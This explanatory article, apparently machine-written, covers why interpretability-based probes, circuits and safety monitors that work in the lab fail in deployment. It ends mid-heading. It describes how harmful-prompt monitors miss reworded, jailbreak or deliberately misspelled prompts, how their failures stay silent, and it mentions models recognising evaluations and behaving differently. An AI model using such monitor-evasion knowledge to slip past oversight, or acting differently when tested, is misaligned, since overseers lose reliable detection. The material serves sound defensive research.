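# Why mechanistic interpretability results from the laboratory often fail in deployment

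## What interpretability tools claim and what the laboratory holds fixed

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. Developers design a language model's training process, but they do not write the procedures that the trained model follows, and they can inspect every number in it without knowing how it arrives at an answer. Researchers try to work that out, mostly in the hope of detecting, correcting or predicting dangerous behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal.

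Researchers test an interpretability tool on a finite set of prompts, usually with a single model, and report a score. A developer who installs the tool in a product needs to know how well that score predicts its performance there. Developers have begun to do this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed Google's deployment of misuse-detecting probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, Google's main language model. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Much of the research on whether such tools remain reliable under new conditions consists of recent preprints on small models with public weights, so readers must often infer how it applies to the largest commercial systems.

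### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its own contribution to the running total:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is an activation, the vector of numbers for one token after layer $\ell$. Attention carries information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately. The word "bank" starts with the same numbers in every sentence, but a few layers later its activation differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans, because attention has added information from the surrounding words.

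A single number in an activation rarely has a meaning that a person could name, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes this as a major obstacle for the field. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers. Projecting an activation onto a direction gives one number, which ideally tracks one concept. Most of the tools below depend on the idea that concepts correspond to directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

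### Four kinds of result

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. A researcher can start from a concept, such as harmful intent, and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, as with probes and steering vectors. Or the researcher can take the network apart first and then try to say what each part does, as with sparse autoencoders and most work on circuits.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property. They collect labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, run them through the model, and save the activation vector $h$ at one layer for each example. They then fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for the harmful prompts. They usually validate the probe by measuring its accuracy on held-out examples. Careful researchers also train the same kind of probe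 on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, the original accuracy reflects the probe's flexibility more than anything in the model.

A successful probe shows only that the activations contain enough information to tell the two groups apart, at least among examples like these. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the information, or even that the probe has found the intended property, since it may have found something correlated with it. They therefore do not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, though Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that others now often do. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by erasing the component of the activation that lies along $w$ and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

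A monitor is a probe or other classifier that runs on live traffic and flags whatever scores above a threshold. Correlation may be good enough for a monitor, because the operator wants detection. A probe also adds very little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. But a monitor that relies on a correlation stops working when that correlation no longer holds.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few active features, drawn from a dictionary with many more entries than the activation has numbers. In the standard version, researchers train it to minimise

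$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstructed activation and $z$ lists the strength of each feature. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises heavy use of features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The training involves no labels. Names come afterwards, when a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and proposes a description, such as "Python code that reads and writes files". The claim is that the feature stands for that concept.

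That claim needs more than one check. Researchers replace the activation $h$ with its reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and measure how much of the model's performance remains. This tests the dictionary as a whole, but a dictionary that passes can still contain features with misleading labels. To test a label, researchers use it alone to predict where the feature will be active in new text, then compare the prediction with where it is actually active. They can also turn the feature up or down and see whether the model's output moves towards or away from the labelled concept.

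A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular task. The textbook example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences, such as by predicting C after A B C A B. In a small two-layer transformer, this circuit consists of two attention heads, which are units that copy information between positions. The head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds information about B. The head in the second layer, working at the final B, uses this information to find C and raise its probability as the next token.

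The claim that a circuit produces a behaviour is causal, and it is stronger than a probe can support. Researchers check that the circuit is necessary by overwriting its activations with neutral reference values, which should damage the behaviour. They check that it is sufficient by overwriting everything outside it, which should leave the behaviour intact. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, or any other explanation, reproduces the full model's behaviour. To compute it, researchers define the task by a dataset of prompts that exercise it, according to Barez and colleagues. The faithfulness score is an average over that dataset, although the circuit's name may refer to a general ability.

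A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations during generation to change its behaviour. They commonly compute the vector $v$ by taking the average activation on examples of the wanted behaviour and subtracting the average on examples of the unwanted behaviour. Each activation $h$ then becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ controls the strength. If the first set contains requests that the model refuses and the second contains requests that it answers, a positive $\alpha$ should make refusal more likely and a negative $\alpha$ less likely. Researchers validate the vector by generating text with and without it, counting how often the behaviour occurs, and checking that unrelated abilities have not suffered. Success shows that the direction influences the behaviour but not how, since the addition can disturb several features at once and work through any of them.

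### The four laboratory conditions

A typical test of any of these tools meets four conditions that can all fail at once in deployment. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay frozen, the prompts come from people who aren't trying to defeat the tool, the test data resemble the training data, and someone knows the right answer for each example. Researchers have good reasons to set up tests this way. If they let the weights and the prompts vary together, for example, they could not tell which had lowered a score.

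Most interpretability research "treats a trained model as static", Barez and colleagues observe, but companies keep changing their models. They fine-tune them, training a finished model further to change its behaviour, often with LoRA, a method that needs little compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. They also quantise them, storing the numbers at lower precision so that the model costs less to run. Neither change updates the probe's vector $w$. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes an "implicit contract" in activation monitoring that a probe trained on the original model will keep reading the same safety-relevant geometry after an update. Suppose a model marks harmful intent by adding a vector of fixed length along $w$, and an update rotates that vector by 60 degrees. The probe now registers half the signal, because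 the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, even though the model still represents harmful intent as strongly as before. SAE dictionaries and circuits are tied to one set of weights in the same way.

A less obvious condition is that prompts are cooperative. Even in a dataset of harmful requests, many state openly what they want. Kramár and colleagues give the example of a short attack prompt that plainly asks how to carry out an SQL injection, a method of breaking into databases. A real attacker whose question is blocked can reword it, hide it in a story or spread it over several turns of conversation. A prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards is known as a jailbreak. Unlike other unusual users, attackers keep using whatever works. A monitor that misses one harmful prompt in a hundred may therefore miss nearly every prompt from an attacker who has found out what the missed prompts have in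 common.

Training and test data often resemble each other because researchers find it convenient to collect one dataset, shuffle it, train on one part and test on the rest. The resulting score is a fair estimate of performance on more examples from the same source, but a poor guide under distribution shift, when the data a tool is used on differs from the data it was built on. If all the harmful examples came from one website and all the harmless ones from another, a probe could separate them by writing style and score just as well on the held-out part, where the same shortcut works. Steering vectors likewise reflect the quirks of the contrasting examples used to build them, and circuits reflect those of the prompts that defined the task. The model and the data can also change at the same time. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026)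 raises this case and adds that collecting and checking new labels for the new setting may be prohibitively expensive.

The last thing the laboratory holds fixed is the known right answer. It comes from human labels or from a model organism, which is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have some unwanted behaviour so that they can test whether an auditing tool finds it. Operators have no such answers for live traffic, which is why they need a monitor. Even a correct laboratory answer can mislead if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently in use.

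### Thresholds, error rates and silent failure

A monitor gives each prompt a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which prompts are flagged. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags, and the miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share it doesn't. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the false-positive rate but cannot reduce either, so the choice depends on how much the operator minds each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on a validation dataset, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. The weights reflect how rare attacks are in user traffic.

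Researchers often prefer a measure that needs no threshold, such as AUC, which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. AUC is convenient for comparing probes, but it can hide the damage that matters to an operator. If an update lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but recall at the old threshold could drop to almost zero.

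A tool fails silently when it gives wrong output that looks normal, without a warning. Interpretability tools are prone to this because a probe returns a number for any activation of the right length, and an SAE returns a list of named features whether or not the names still fit.

A monitor's failure is especially hard to notice when the events it should detect are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%. If recall falls from 97% to 10% and nothing else changes, the number of flagged prompts falls only from about 10,096 to 10,009 a day.

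| Per day | Recall 97% | Recall 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 97 | 10 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 3 | 90 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Total alerts | 10,096 | 10,009 |

The monitor now misses thirty times as many harmful prompts, but the number of alerts has fallen by only 87, less than 1%. Chance alone could explain a drop that small. If each harmless prompt independently had a 1% chance of triggering an alert, the daily number of false alarms would have a standard deviation of about 100, and real traffic varies more than that between weekdays and weekends.

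Reading the alerts would help somewhat. A reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would expect to find about ten real cases before the failure and one after it. But a day with fewer attacks would produce the same decline, and the reviewer could not tell the two apart from the alerts alone, because they don't include the prompts the monitor missed. A more direct check is to send the monitor a set of prompts already known to be harmful, at regular intervals and after every update, and count how many it flags. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* calls the failure it studies "invisible without remeasurement", and this check is the kind of remeasurement required. It restores the known right answers, but only for the kinds of attack that someone thought to include.

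## A circuit in GPT-2 tested beyond its template sentences

Researchers can recheck a circuit more easily than a monitor because they don't need prompts that somebody has labelled as harmful. They only have to run the circuit beside the full model on new prompts and see whether the two agree. Several groups have done this for the best-known circuit in a language model, which performs indirect object identification, a narrow skill in English grammar. The circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. Although it is a research finding and not a safeguard in a product, it is an unusually detailed account of the inside of a language model, so it is a good case for testing how widely such accounts hold.

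### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts.

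One simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure, and that three groups of these heads do most of the computation.

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John", meaning that they take information from that position, and they record that the name has occurred before.
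- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last word, "to". They pick up that record and steer the name mover heads away from both occurrences of "John".
- Name mover heads also act at the last word. They raise the probability of whichever name they attend to, which by now is mostly "Mary".

Four smaller groups of heads complete the circuit. Previous token heads and induction heads work in pairs, providing a second way to detect the repeated name. Negative name mover heads lower the probability of the name they attend to, perhaps to limit confident mistakes. Backup name mover heads normally contribute little, but they take over when a researcher disables the ordinary name movers.

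Wang and colleagues found these groups by ablation, which means overwriting the outputs of components. Overwriting with zeros gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on a typical non-zero value. The researchers instead used each component's average output over prompts from the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. This average still shows that there is a name at a given position, but not which name it is or whether it is repeated.

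They then worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its output with the one it gave on a three-name prompt, but only along the direct path to the model's final scores, and measured how far the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank. The heads with the largest effect were the name movers. They repeated the procedure with the name movers, instead of the final scores, as the destination and found the S-inhibition heads. They also tested each group's supposed role. For example, when they simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among the head's top five outputs in over 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head.

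Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their circuit failed the hardest of their own tests. They also acknowledged leaving the MLPs out of the analysis, although ablating every MLP after the first made the model unable to do the task. The backup heads were also a problem, because they show that ablation can change the mechanism it is supposed to measure.

### The worst prompts

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a workshop paper, looked at the prompts on which the IOI circuit and two others matched the full model worst. Researchers at the time mostly judged a circuit by how well it matched the model on average. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model without MLPs, predicts which parameter a Python function's documentation should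 describe next.

For each prompt they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output and the circuit's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_t M(t)\,\ln\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

Here $M(t)$ and $C(t)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token $t$. The divergence is 0 when the two agree exactly. If the model is almost certain of "Mary", a divergence of 0.1 means the circuit gives "Mary" a probability of about 90%, and a divergence of 6 means it gives "Mary" about 0.25%.

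An average can look good while a minority of prompts go badly wrong. Suppose a circuit has a divergence of 0.1 on 950 prompts and 6 on another 50. Its mean is

$$\frac{950 \times 0.1 + 50 \times 6}{1000} = 0.395$$

A circuit that is nearly perfect on 95% of prompts and useless on the rest can have a mean divergence of 0.395. A circuit with a divergence of 0.395 on every prompt has the same mean, but it would give "Mary" about two-thirds of the probability each time.

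To run a circuit without the rest of the model, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso overwrote every connection outside it with the values from a second prompt, the patch prompt. The choice of patch prompt turned out to matter a great deal. In the original IOI dataset, the patch prompt shares its place and object with the test prompt and only the names differ. In their main test, the researchers allowed any patch prompt from the same task. They evaluated a million pairs in each condition and obtained these divergences:

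| Circuit | Patch prompt | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.65 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| IOI | any | 5.15 | 5.12 | 7.99 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 1.11 | 3.29 | 4.57 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 3.66 | 6.66 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
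| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 2.07 | 3.77 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

The researchers defend the unrestricted test by arguing that the IOI explanation makes no use of places or objects, so swapping them should do no harm. This is a fair objection to the explanation as Wang and colleagues stated it. But the IOI circuit's mean divergence rises almost ninefold under this test, so much of it must come from the harsher ablation. The matched rows are better evidence about the tail because they are closer to how researchers originally tested these circuits. Even in those rows, the worst IOI pair lies more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

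The circuit failed on ordinary-looking prompts. In one of them, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top answer was "Stephen" and the circuit's was "Jacob". In all ten of the worst matched pairs that the researchers list, the circuit chose the giver over the recipient. Kisses and necklaces appear often among the failures, so the researchers suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. That can't explain every failure, since four of the ten worst pairs in the unrestricted test involve a basketball. The dataset contains only eight objects, and the circuit's performance on others is unknown.

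The docstring circuit had a different weakness. Seven of its ten worst unrestricted pairs used the same function as the patch prompt. That function had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to output "file" even though the word was not in the test prompt. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst unrestricted pairs. Those pairs combined late years such as 1694, which leave few valid answers, with patch years ending in 01, which allow nearly all of them.

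### How many prompts a percentile needs

A researcher who reports a 99th percentile from a sample may have been lucky and drawn too few bad prompts. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give a formula for guarding against this. Draw $n$ independent prompts, sort their divergences from low to high, and take the one at position $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$ as the estimate $\hat{x}_p$, where $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. The probability that the estimate is at least as large as the true percentile $x_p$ is

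$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \geq x_p) = F_{\mathrm{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\big)$$

where $F_{\mathrm{Binom}}$ is the cumulative binomial distribution.

For the 99th percentile ($p = 0.99$), with $\epsilon = 0.005$ and 95% confidence, the exact formula requires 1,049 prompts. The position is then $\lceil 0.995 \times 1049 \rceil = 1044$, which is the sixth-largest divergence in the sample. About 10.5 of the 1,049 divergences should exceed the true 99th percentile. The sixth-largest is too low only if five or fewer do, and the chance of that is just under 5%. The researchers also give a simpler bound, $1 - \exp(-2n\epsilon^2)$, which requires 59,915 prompts for the same guarantee.

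Testing a circuit in GPT-2 on a thousand prompts takes little effort. But the guarantee puts no bound on how badly the circuit performs on the worst 1% of prompts, which are the ones an adversary would look for. It also covers only the distribution that the researcher sampled, so a test on 1,049 sentences with eight objects provides no assurance about sentences with other objects.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) deliberately tested simplified models on data that differed from the training data. They trained transformers on controlled tasks, including balanced brackets and code completion, then simplified the models' internal representations by reducing their dimensions or grouping them into clusters. The simplified models matched the originals closely on data like the training data, but less closely on tests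 of systematic generalisation, in which a model must apply the same rules to new structures. Researchers would use these simplifications for the same purpose as circuits, to understand how a model works.

### Circuits from one kind of prompt, tested on another

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) built 32 variants of four tasks to test circuits in the open-weight models GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The variants of the indirect object identification (IOI) task change the order of the two names, add a third person or an extra sentence, use the passive, or replace the names with letters, as in "Person X gave a drink to Person". For each variant, they derived a circuit from 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 new prompts from that variant and on the new prompts from related variants. Every circuit kept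 5% of the model's connections, or about 1,600 of 32,491 in GPT-2 small.

They scored faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the model scores 1 and one that is no better than total ablation scores 0, although scores can fall outside this range.

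Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure when a circuit taken from one variant fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. Of the 21 IOI pairs, 3 transferred in both directions, 14 in one and 4 in neither. Transfer between names and letters failed in both directions in all three models.

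Some of the drops were large. Another task, entity binding, uses prompts that state which box each of several items is in and then ask what one box contains. A person would hardly think of questions about the first and the eighth of eight items as different tasks, but in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit derived from questions about the first item scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuit derived from questions about the eighth item scored 0.93 on them.

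However, small circuits can score poorly even on the prompts they were derived from, which complicates the comparison. The seven IOI circuits in GPT-2 small scored only between 0.52 and 0.85 on their own prompt variants. On prompts with an extra sentence, the circuit derived from those prompts scored 0.56, while the circuit derived from prompts that mention the giver first scored 0.89. A low score by a variant's own circuit is easier for other circuits to match, so some of the successful transfers may be weak evidence of generalization.

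Those circuits came from a method called EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of all connections at once from gradients. Rai and colleagues also ran a slower method on GPT-2 small that ablates connections one at a time. At the same 5% size, its IOI circuits scored between 0.87 and 1.06 on their own variants. If weak circuits were the reason for the failures between names and letters, the gap should have closed, but it grew:

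| Method | Test prompts | Circuit from names | Circuit from letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | names | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Gradient estimate | letters | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Direct ablation | names | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Direct ablation | letters | 0.62 | 0.90 |

GPT-2 small answered 99.8% of the prompts with letters correctly, so they were not hard for it. Difficulty is a more plausible explanation for the results on the three-person prompts, where the model's accuracy was 60.8%.

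A failed transfer may not mean that the model has a second mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a plain copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied only how common the copied tokens were and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits had different connections, but they worked on one another's prompts, and a core shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. A difference in connections is therefore weak evidence of a second mechanism, since several sets of connections may fit the same computation.

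The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Rai and colleagues included their own copying task, and its circuits transferred in both directions in all nine pairs. They also base their argument more on scores than on which connections the circuits share. The overlap between two circuits is the share of their combined connections that both contain. Even circuits from two halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58, so the overlaps of 0.30 to 0.48 in the seven worst pairs would be weak evidence alone.

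Bayat Makou and colleagues found another problem with such tests. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the discovery method rejected, so they test a larger circuit than the one in the diagram. In the group's experiments, this inflated accuracy by up to 0.85 compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Whether a circuit claims only its own prompts

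A defender of the IOI circuit could reply that the claim covered only 15 templates with ordinary names, so the letter prompts are a different task and don't count against it. This reply is partly convincing, and the greater-than circuit shows that a narrow claim can hold up well.

But it doesn't cover the necklaces and kisses, which were in the IOI dataset all along, or what happened when Rai and colleagues pooled the two name orders. The circuit that direct ablation found on the pooled prompts scored 0.94 overall and 0.95 on prompts that mention the giver first. It scored only 0.57 on prompts that mention the recipient first, as in the original sentence about Mary and John, but a researcher who saw only the overall score would have no reason to suspect a problem. The overall score need not lie midway between the other two because it is a ratio of averages in which the two orders can carry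 different weight.

The reply also holds only if a dataset identifies one mechanism, and Rai and colleagues show that it may not. They mixed equal numbers of IOI and copying prompts and searched for a single circuit in GPT-2 small. That circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. A circuit found using only copying prompts scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than total ablation, and one found using only IOI prompts scored 0.24 on copying. So a circuit can score respectably on "the task distribution" even when that distribution contains two unrelated tasks.

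Restricting the claim to the template sentences also gives up most of what people want from a circuit. Sharkey and colleagues' standard was prediction on arbitrary inputs. Using a circuit to predict behaviour on a new prompt requires knowing whether the prompt falls within the circuit's range, and these experiments suggest that intuition is a bad guide to that. Few people would have guessed that the order of two names or the position of a box in a list could put a prompt outside that range.

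### Smaller claims: groups of prompts and single prompts

Rai and colleagues propose a method that records which connections matter for each prompt, groups prompts with similar patterns, and derives one circuit per group. On GPT-2 small, it separated the name prompts from the letter prompts perfectly without labels, although the researchers set the number of groups. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, it kept the variants largely apart every time, and in four cases the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Circuits from random groups did so in two cases. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. It is promising only for the clearest cases, and how to assign a new prompt to a group remains an open question.

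Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, go further and look for a separate circuit for every prompt. This avoids the question of how widely a circuit applies, since a query circuit is meant to explain only one answer. It also suits a developer who wants to know why a model gave specific medical advice, which a circuit for a grammatical skill can't explain.

At first, the single-prompt circuits performed worse than the general one. With 1,000 connections, about 3% of the total in GPT-2 small, a circuit derived from one IOI prompt recovered on average less than 50% of the model's performance on that prompt, while one derived from the whole dataset recovered about 65% across the dataset. Wu and Barez attribute this to noise in the gradients, which averages out only over many prompts, and to the method's scoring each connection separately, which ignores how connections combine. They also noticed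 that a circuit derived from a paraphrase sometimes explained the original prompt better than the prompt's own circuit, so they generate many candidate circuits and keep the best. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this approach uses 1.3% of the model's connections to recover about 60% of its performance on a question.

They had to change the faithfulness score as well. On one marketing question, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a margin for the right answer of −0.04, falling to −0.16 when the researchers corrupted the question, while the circuit's margin was 0.10. The usual score divides by the small gap between the first two numbers and gives the circuit 2.15, which looks like more than complete success. Wu and Barez instead measure how far the circuit deviates from the model in either direction:

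$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

Here $L$ is the margin, $q$ is the question and $q'$ is its corrupted version. The circuit's margin differs from the model's by 0.14, which is more than the gap of 0.12, so the circuit scores 0.

The score compares one number from the circuit with one number from the model, so when the best of many candidate circuits is chosen, it may match the model only by luck. Averaging over a dataset gives some protection against this that a single prompt does not. Testing the chosen circuit on paraphrases of the question would help to tell a real explanation from a lucky match, but it would again raise the problem of how wide a range of prompts a circuit should explain.

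## Harmful-prompt probes tested on new datasets and on typing errors

A probe for harmful prompts has to classify whatever users type, so researchers can't limit their claims about it to one kind of sentence, as they can with a circuit. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) built such probes in the usual way and then tested them on prompts from other sources.

The researchers combine two public datasets, one of harmless instructions, such as Alpaca, and one of harmful requests, such as BeaverTailsEval. They set aside a random 20% of the prompts for testing and train a probe on the last layer's activation at the last token of each remaining prompt.

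Every Alpaca prompt counts as harmless and every BeaverTailsEval prompt as harmful, so a probe can pass this test by detecting a prompt's source instead of its harmfulness, as with any random split between two sources. Accuracy was over 98% for every combination of model and dataset.

Wang and colleagues then trained 14 probes, two for each of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and tested them on three datasets that were not in their training data. All used Alpaca as the harmless set. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models, in percent.

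| Harmful training set | Held-out prompts, same sources | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100.0 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as a drop of 15 to 99 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on the harmless prompts and by 56 to 99 on the harmful ones, where accuracy is the same as recall. Larger models did not help. For example, the ForbiddenQuestions probe caught 7.5% of HarmBench prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5% on Llama-3.1-70B.

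Nine of the 14 probes flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless ones. So besides having the wrong threshold, these probes ranked requests wrongly, at least among the highest scores.

### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what the probes were responding to. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, on the same data, and these scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. This shows that a classifier can separate the datasets without any grasp of meaning, though not that the probes relied on word counts. A probe on the models' first layer, where little processing has happened, also scored 94% to 98%.

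In a more direct control, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on the phrasing of instructions. The paraphrase result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because probes of this kind classify most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, including those in AdvBench. They might have classified the paraphrases correctly only because the wording was unfamiliar.

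Single alarming words also caused false positives. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained them, such as how to kill a Python process.

Three of the models answered correctly on 96.5% to 100% of prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench when the researchers asked them directly whether each prompt was harmful. Wang and colleagues infer that the probes failed to use information the models had. However, asking the question also changes the activations, so that information may not have been available in the same form at the token the probes read.

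### Typing errors near the end of a message

A monitor also receives prompts that differ from its training data in smaller ways. In the workshop paper *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), who all work for the security company Zenity, tested prompts with ordinary typing errors. They treat typos as noise rather than an attack, but note that an attacker could easily make the same edits on purpose.

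They began with the activations. They took 100 harmless prompts, replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and compared the activation at that token with the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the typo rotated the activation by 43 to 56 degrees on average and left its length almost unchanged. Rotating a vector of length $R$ by an angle $\theta$ moves it by

$$\|h' - h\| = 2R\sin(\theta/2)$$

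At 50 degrees, this is $0.85R$, so the activation moves by 85% of its length. For comparison, the final activations of two different prompts in Llama were 34.6 degrees apart on average.

The typo's effect fell below 15% of its original size within about 10 tokens. A plausible reason is that the activation at the typo starts from the wrong token's embedding, while later positions receive the error only through attention, which mixes it with information from the rest of the prompt. The damage to a probe therefore depends on how far the error is from the token the probe reads. A typo ten tokens before the end rotated Llama's final activation by 4.7 degrees. Changing a final question mark to a full stop rotated it by 7.9 degrees, and changing it to a slash rotated it by 26.4 degrees.

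A probe that reads only the last token is poorly suited to handling typing errors. David and colleagues trained a linear probe of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, using a much broader dataset than usual, with 168,440 prompts from 29 public sources. About a third of the prompts were malicious, including scams, jailbreaks and prompt injections (inserted instructions meant to override the operator's). The researchers then made up to five edits to each test prompt: a typo in the last word, another a few words earlier, a misplaced capital, a full stop in place of a question mark, and an added or missing final full stop. The edits changed 3.3 characters on average.

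At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, which means the miss rate rose more than fivefold. The edits changed the models' answers much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge, rated the three models' interpretations of the user's intent as unchanged in at least 96% of cases and their responses as equivalent in 82% to 96%.

David and colleagues do not claim that users make this particular combination of errors, so the 12-point loss is a stress-test result rather than an estimate for normal traffic. They measured this loss on only one model, whereas the rotation appeared in all three.

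### Why AUC hid the loss

AUC fell only from 0.9980 to 0.9925, a change that few people would investigate. The reason is that AUC averages recall over every possible false-positive rate $f$:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{recall}(f)\, df$$

An operator who can tolerate 1% false alarms uses only the first hundredth of the range of false-positive rates. If recall fell to zero there, AUC would lose at most 0.01. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the typos reduce recall by only 2.8 points. If the loss of recall shrank linearly from 12.0 points at 1% to 2.8 points at 5%, it would average 7.4 points between those rates and contribute $0.074 \times 0.04 \approx 0.003$ to the fall in AUC, over half of the total.

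The damage was also concentrated in a minority of prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median harmful prompt's score did not change, but one in twenty harmful prompts lost 0.49 or more. AUC stayed high because it measures how often a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, and nearly all of those pairs stayed in the right order.

David and colleagues measured the 85.4% recall after resetting the threshold to give 1% false alarms on the misspelled prompts, so resetting it again would not recover the lost recall. An operator who kept the old threshold would probably also see slightly more false alarms, because the typos slightly raised the average score of harmless prompts.

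### Reading a few tokens later

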